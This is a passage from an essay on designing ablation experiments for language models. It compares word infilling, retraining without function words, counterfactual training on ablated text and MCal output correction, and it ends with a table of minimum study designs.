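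This is a serious fault for function words. In "rebecca … criticizing him", BERT would probably put most of its probability on "was" and "is". If "was" gets a probability of 0.9, the score loses nine tenths of the word's effect, and much of the rest too, because "is" has nearly the same effect. A model that uses "was" every time could get almost the same score as one that ignores it.

The method measures what a word adds to what its context already implies. This comes closer to answering the question about the text than the question about the model.

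Pham and colleagues point out that leaving the original word out of the average makes the input unnatural again when BERT is nearly certain of that word, because all the alternatives are implausible.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) ran into the same difficulty in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. In their first trials, BERT put nearly all its probability on one or a few very common words. They switched to a version of GPT-2 that fills each gap with one to seven tokens. Because they were studying hate-speech detectors, they trained it only on neutral text to keep it from adding new hateful phrases. The new model gave them more varied replacements, but a grammar test has no equivalent of neutral text, and replacements of varying length would shift the position numbers.

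Replacing missing words with generated ones may be more useful when many words are missing at once. Pham and colleagues also tried this in LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and estimates each word's importance from the results. Deleting the 30% of words that LIME ranked highest and retraining left accuracy at 77.5%. When BERT filled the gaps left by LIME's random removals, accuracy in the same test was 70.8%, so the words ranked highest were more informative. The new ranking did not agree better with the words people had marked as important. Removing all function words also leaves many gaps, but BERT would fill many of them with the original words, so the ablation would remove very little.

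### A model trained without the cue

The retrained comparison estimates how much of a drop comes from information that is no longer in the text. Yang and colleagues provide the numbers for one. Their natural-English models scored 72.7% on intact sentences, and the models trained without function words scored 60.7% on sentences without them. If $A$ is the natural-English models' accuracy after deletion, their drop splits into two parts:

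$$72.7 - A = (72.7 - 60.7) + (60.7 - A)$$

The first bracket, 12.0 points, is the drop due to lost information, and the second is the drop due to unfamiliar input. The paper does not report $A$. If $A$ were 58%, unfamiliar input would account for 2.7 of the 14.7 points lost. If it were 52%, unfamiliar input would account for 8.7 of 20.7 points. Lost information accounts for more than half of the drop as long as $A$ is between 50% and 60.7%.

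The split is only approximate, because the retrained models had no function words to help them discover phrases and so may know less grammar than the natural-English models. A model with better grammar might score above 60.7% on the same shortened sentences, in which case lost information would account for less than 12.0 points.

The 12.0-point estimate could also be too low, because the retrained models may have learned to use word order or verb endings where the natural-English models use function words. In that case, some of the natural-English models' reliance on function words has been counted as unfamiliarity. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

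Yang and colleagues checked that the models had learned their own versions of English by asking each model to pick out, from seven versions, the one it was trained on. The models trained without function words were right 97% of the time, about the same as the natural-English models. That score may overstate how well they learned their version, because sentences without function words are shorter, and shorter sentences tend to be more probable. This would help these models if the test compared whole-sentence probabilities. The MoreFunction models scored 6%, well below the 14% expected from guessing, so the test seems to reflect how predictable each version is as well as how well a model learned it.

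Separate results for each kind of grammar are more useful than the average:

| BLiMP phenomenon | Natural English | Trained without function words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of "himself", "herself" and similar words | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0.0 |
| Ellipsis (omitting words that the context supplies) | 79.3% | 69.9% | 9.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 68.5% | 54.0% | 14.5 |
| Irregular verb forms | 89.7% | 59.1% | 30.6 |

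The pairs in the top row, such as "katherine can't help herself" against "himself", are a good check on deletion because models that never saw a function word did equally well on them. If the natural-English models score lower on these pairs after deletion, it can't be because they lost information that the task requires.

The bottom row probably overstates how much function words help a model learn about verbs. BLiMP contrasts "Aaron broke the unicycle" with "Aaron broken the unicycle". Removing function words turns the correct sentence "Aaron has broken the unicycle" into "aaron broken unicycle", so the sentence BLiMP marks as wrong becomes an ordinary one. Much of the 30.6-point gap may come from pairs in which both sentences are now acceptable.

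Retraining also means training several new models for each kind of removal, which is manageable for GPT-2 Small but not for a large commercial model.

### Training on randomly ablated input

Instead of training a new model from scratch, one can train the model on both whole and incomplete texts, so that it learns from complete language while getting used to gaps. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. It works as follows:

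1. Take an ordinary batch of labelled training texts.
2. Make a copy of each text and randomly choose to keep 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens.
3. Remove the rest with the method planned for the test, such as attention masking.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together, giving each copy the same label as its original.

Across six text-classification tasks, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, and on one task accuracy rose slightly. But the models handled missing words much better. For a language model, the labels are the next words, so ordinary text would be enough.

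It is harder to tell whether training on incomplete texts changes the reliance that the test is meant to measure. Hase and colleagues searched for the tokens whose removal most reduced a classifier's confidence. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the best set found by random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in an ordinary model but only 31.6 points in a model trained on incomplete texts. On sentence pairs the difference was small, with drops of 87.4 points in the ordinary model and 84.6 in the other.

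They take the larger drops in ordinary models as a sign that unfamiliar input distorts the measurement, which is probably part of the explanation. But a model trained to answer from a fraction of the text may also learn backup cues and so really depend less on any particular words, which would produce the same numbers.

I therefore expect testing the adapted model to give a cleaner measurement, but of a somewhat different model. For function words, a researcher could remove fewer tokens during training and choose them at random from all word classes, because removing only function words would teach the model to do without the cue under study. I would also compare the original and adapted models on intact pairs, including their margins. If the results differ much, the adapted model is a poor stand-in for the original, and even if they match, the two models could still be using different cues.

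### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct only its final scores. Their method, MCal, is meant for missingness bias, where removing features pushes a model towards certain answers. If $z$ is the list of scores a model gives to the possible answers, the corrected scores are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of constants. To fit them, one runs the model on many inputs, both intact and ablated, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the corrected answer on each ablated input matches the model's own answer on the intact one as often as possible. The procedure never uses the true answers. For a question with four options, it has just 20 numbers to fit, and because the fitting problem is convex, standard methods will not get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

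The size of the bias depends on how much is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each share of removed features. These are the average biases for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the two sets of medical questions mentioned earlier:

| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced by a meaningless string | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Words deleted | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention to words blocked | 0.027 | 0.140 |
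| Model fine-tuned on incomplete questions | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Outputs corrected with MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The correction nearly eliminated the bias, while fine-tuning did little to reduce it. Part of this advantage may come from using a separate correction for each rate of removal, since a single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining. Blocking attention caused less bias than deletion on both sets, in a much newer model than the BERT classifiers that Hase and colleagues tested.

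A related method, ReCalX, adjusts a model's confidence on altered inputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, developed it after finding that models give unreliable probabilities on such inputs. Better confidence estimates would not necessarily correct the skew towards one answer that MCal targets.

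For minimal pairs, the correction requires a property that the model's answers can be skewed toward, such as plural number. In the earlier invented test of 1,000 pairs, an ablation cut accuracy from 90% to 59% because the model came to prefer plurals. The correction could subtract a constant from the score of every plural sentence. If this raised accuracy to 68%, a skew that a constant can fix would account for 9 of the 31 lost points, and 22 would remain. Many BLiMP sets have no such property, so there is nothing to correct.

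Applying MCal to a language model's next-word scores would be impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, $W$ would have more than a billion entries, several times the number of weights in GPT-2 Small. For cases with many possible answers, Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler $W$ that gives each score only its own weight. MCal also needs the model's raw scores, which companies do not always provide.

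The correction leaves the model and its use of function words unchanged, but it can change the measurement of that use because it is meant to make answers on ablated input match those on intact input. If the model used function words mainly to avoid choosing too many plurals, ablating them would cause the skew that the correction removes, and real reliance would look like an artefact. Reporting the drop with and without the correction lets readers see how much the result depends on it.

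### Choosing a design

Few studies can run every control, and most questions need only one or two. Each design below assumes that the study uses the same valid pairs before and after the ablation, and several seeds if the claim is about a type of model.

| Question | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| Does removing function words lower this model's accuracy? | Intact and ablated scores |
| Do they matter more than other words? | Add removal of equally many matched words, over several random draws |
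| Do position numbers explain why deletion and masking differ? | Deletion and masking, each with old and new numbers |
| Is the model sensitive to which function word appears? | Replacement with other function words that have the same number of tokens |
| How much of the drop might come from lost information? | Add a model trained without function words, with results for each phenomenon |
| How much might come from unfamiliar gaps? | Add a copy trained on randomly ablated text, and compare both models on intact pairs |
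| Does the ablation push answers in one direction? | Count the answers of each type, then fit an output correction on separate pairs |
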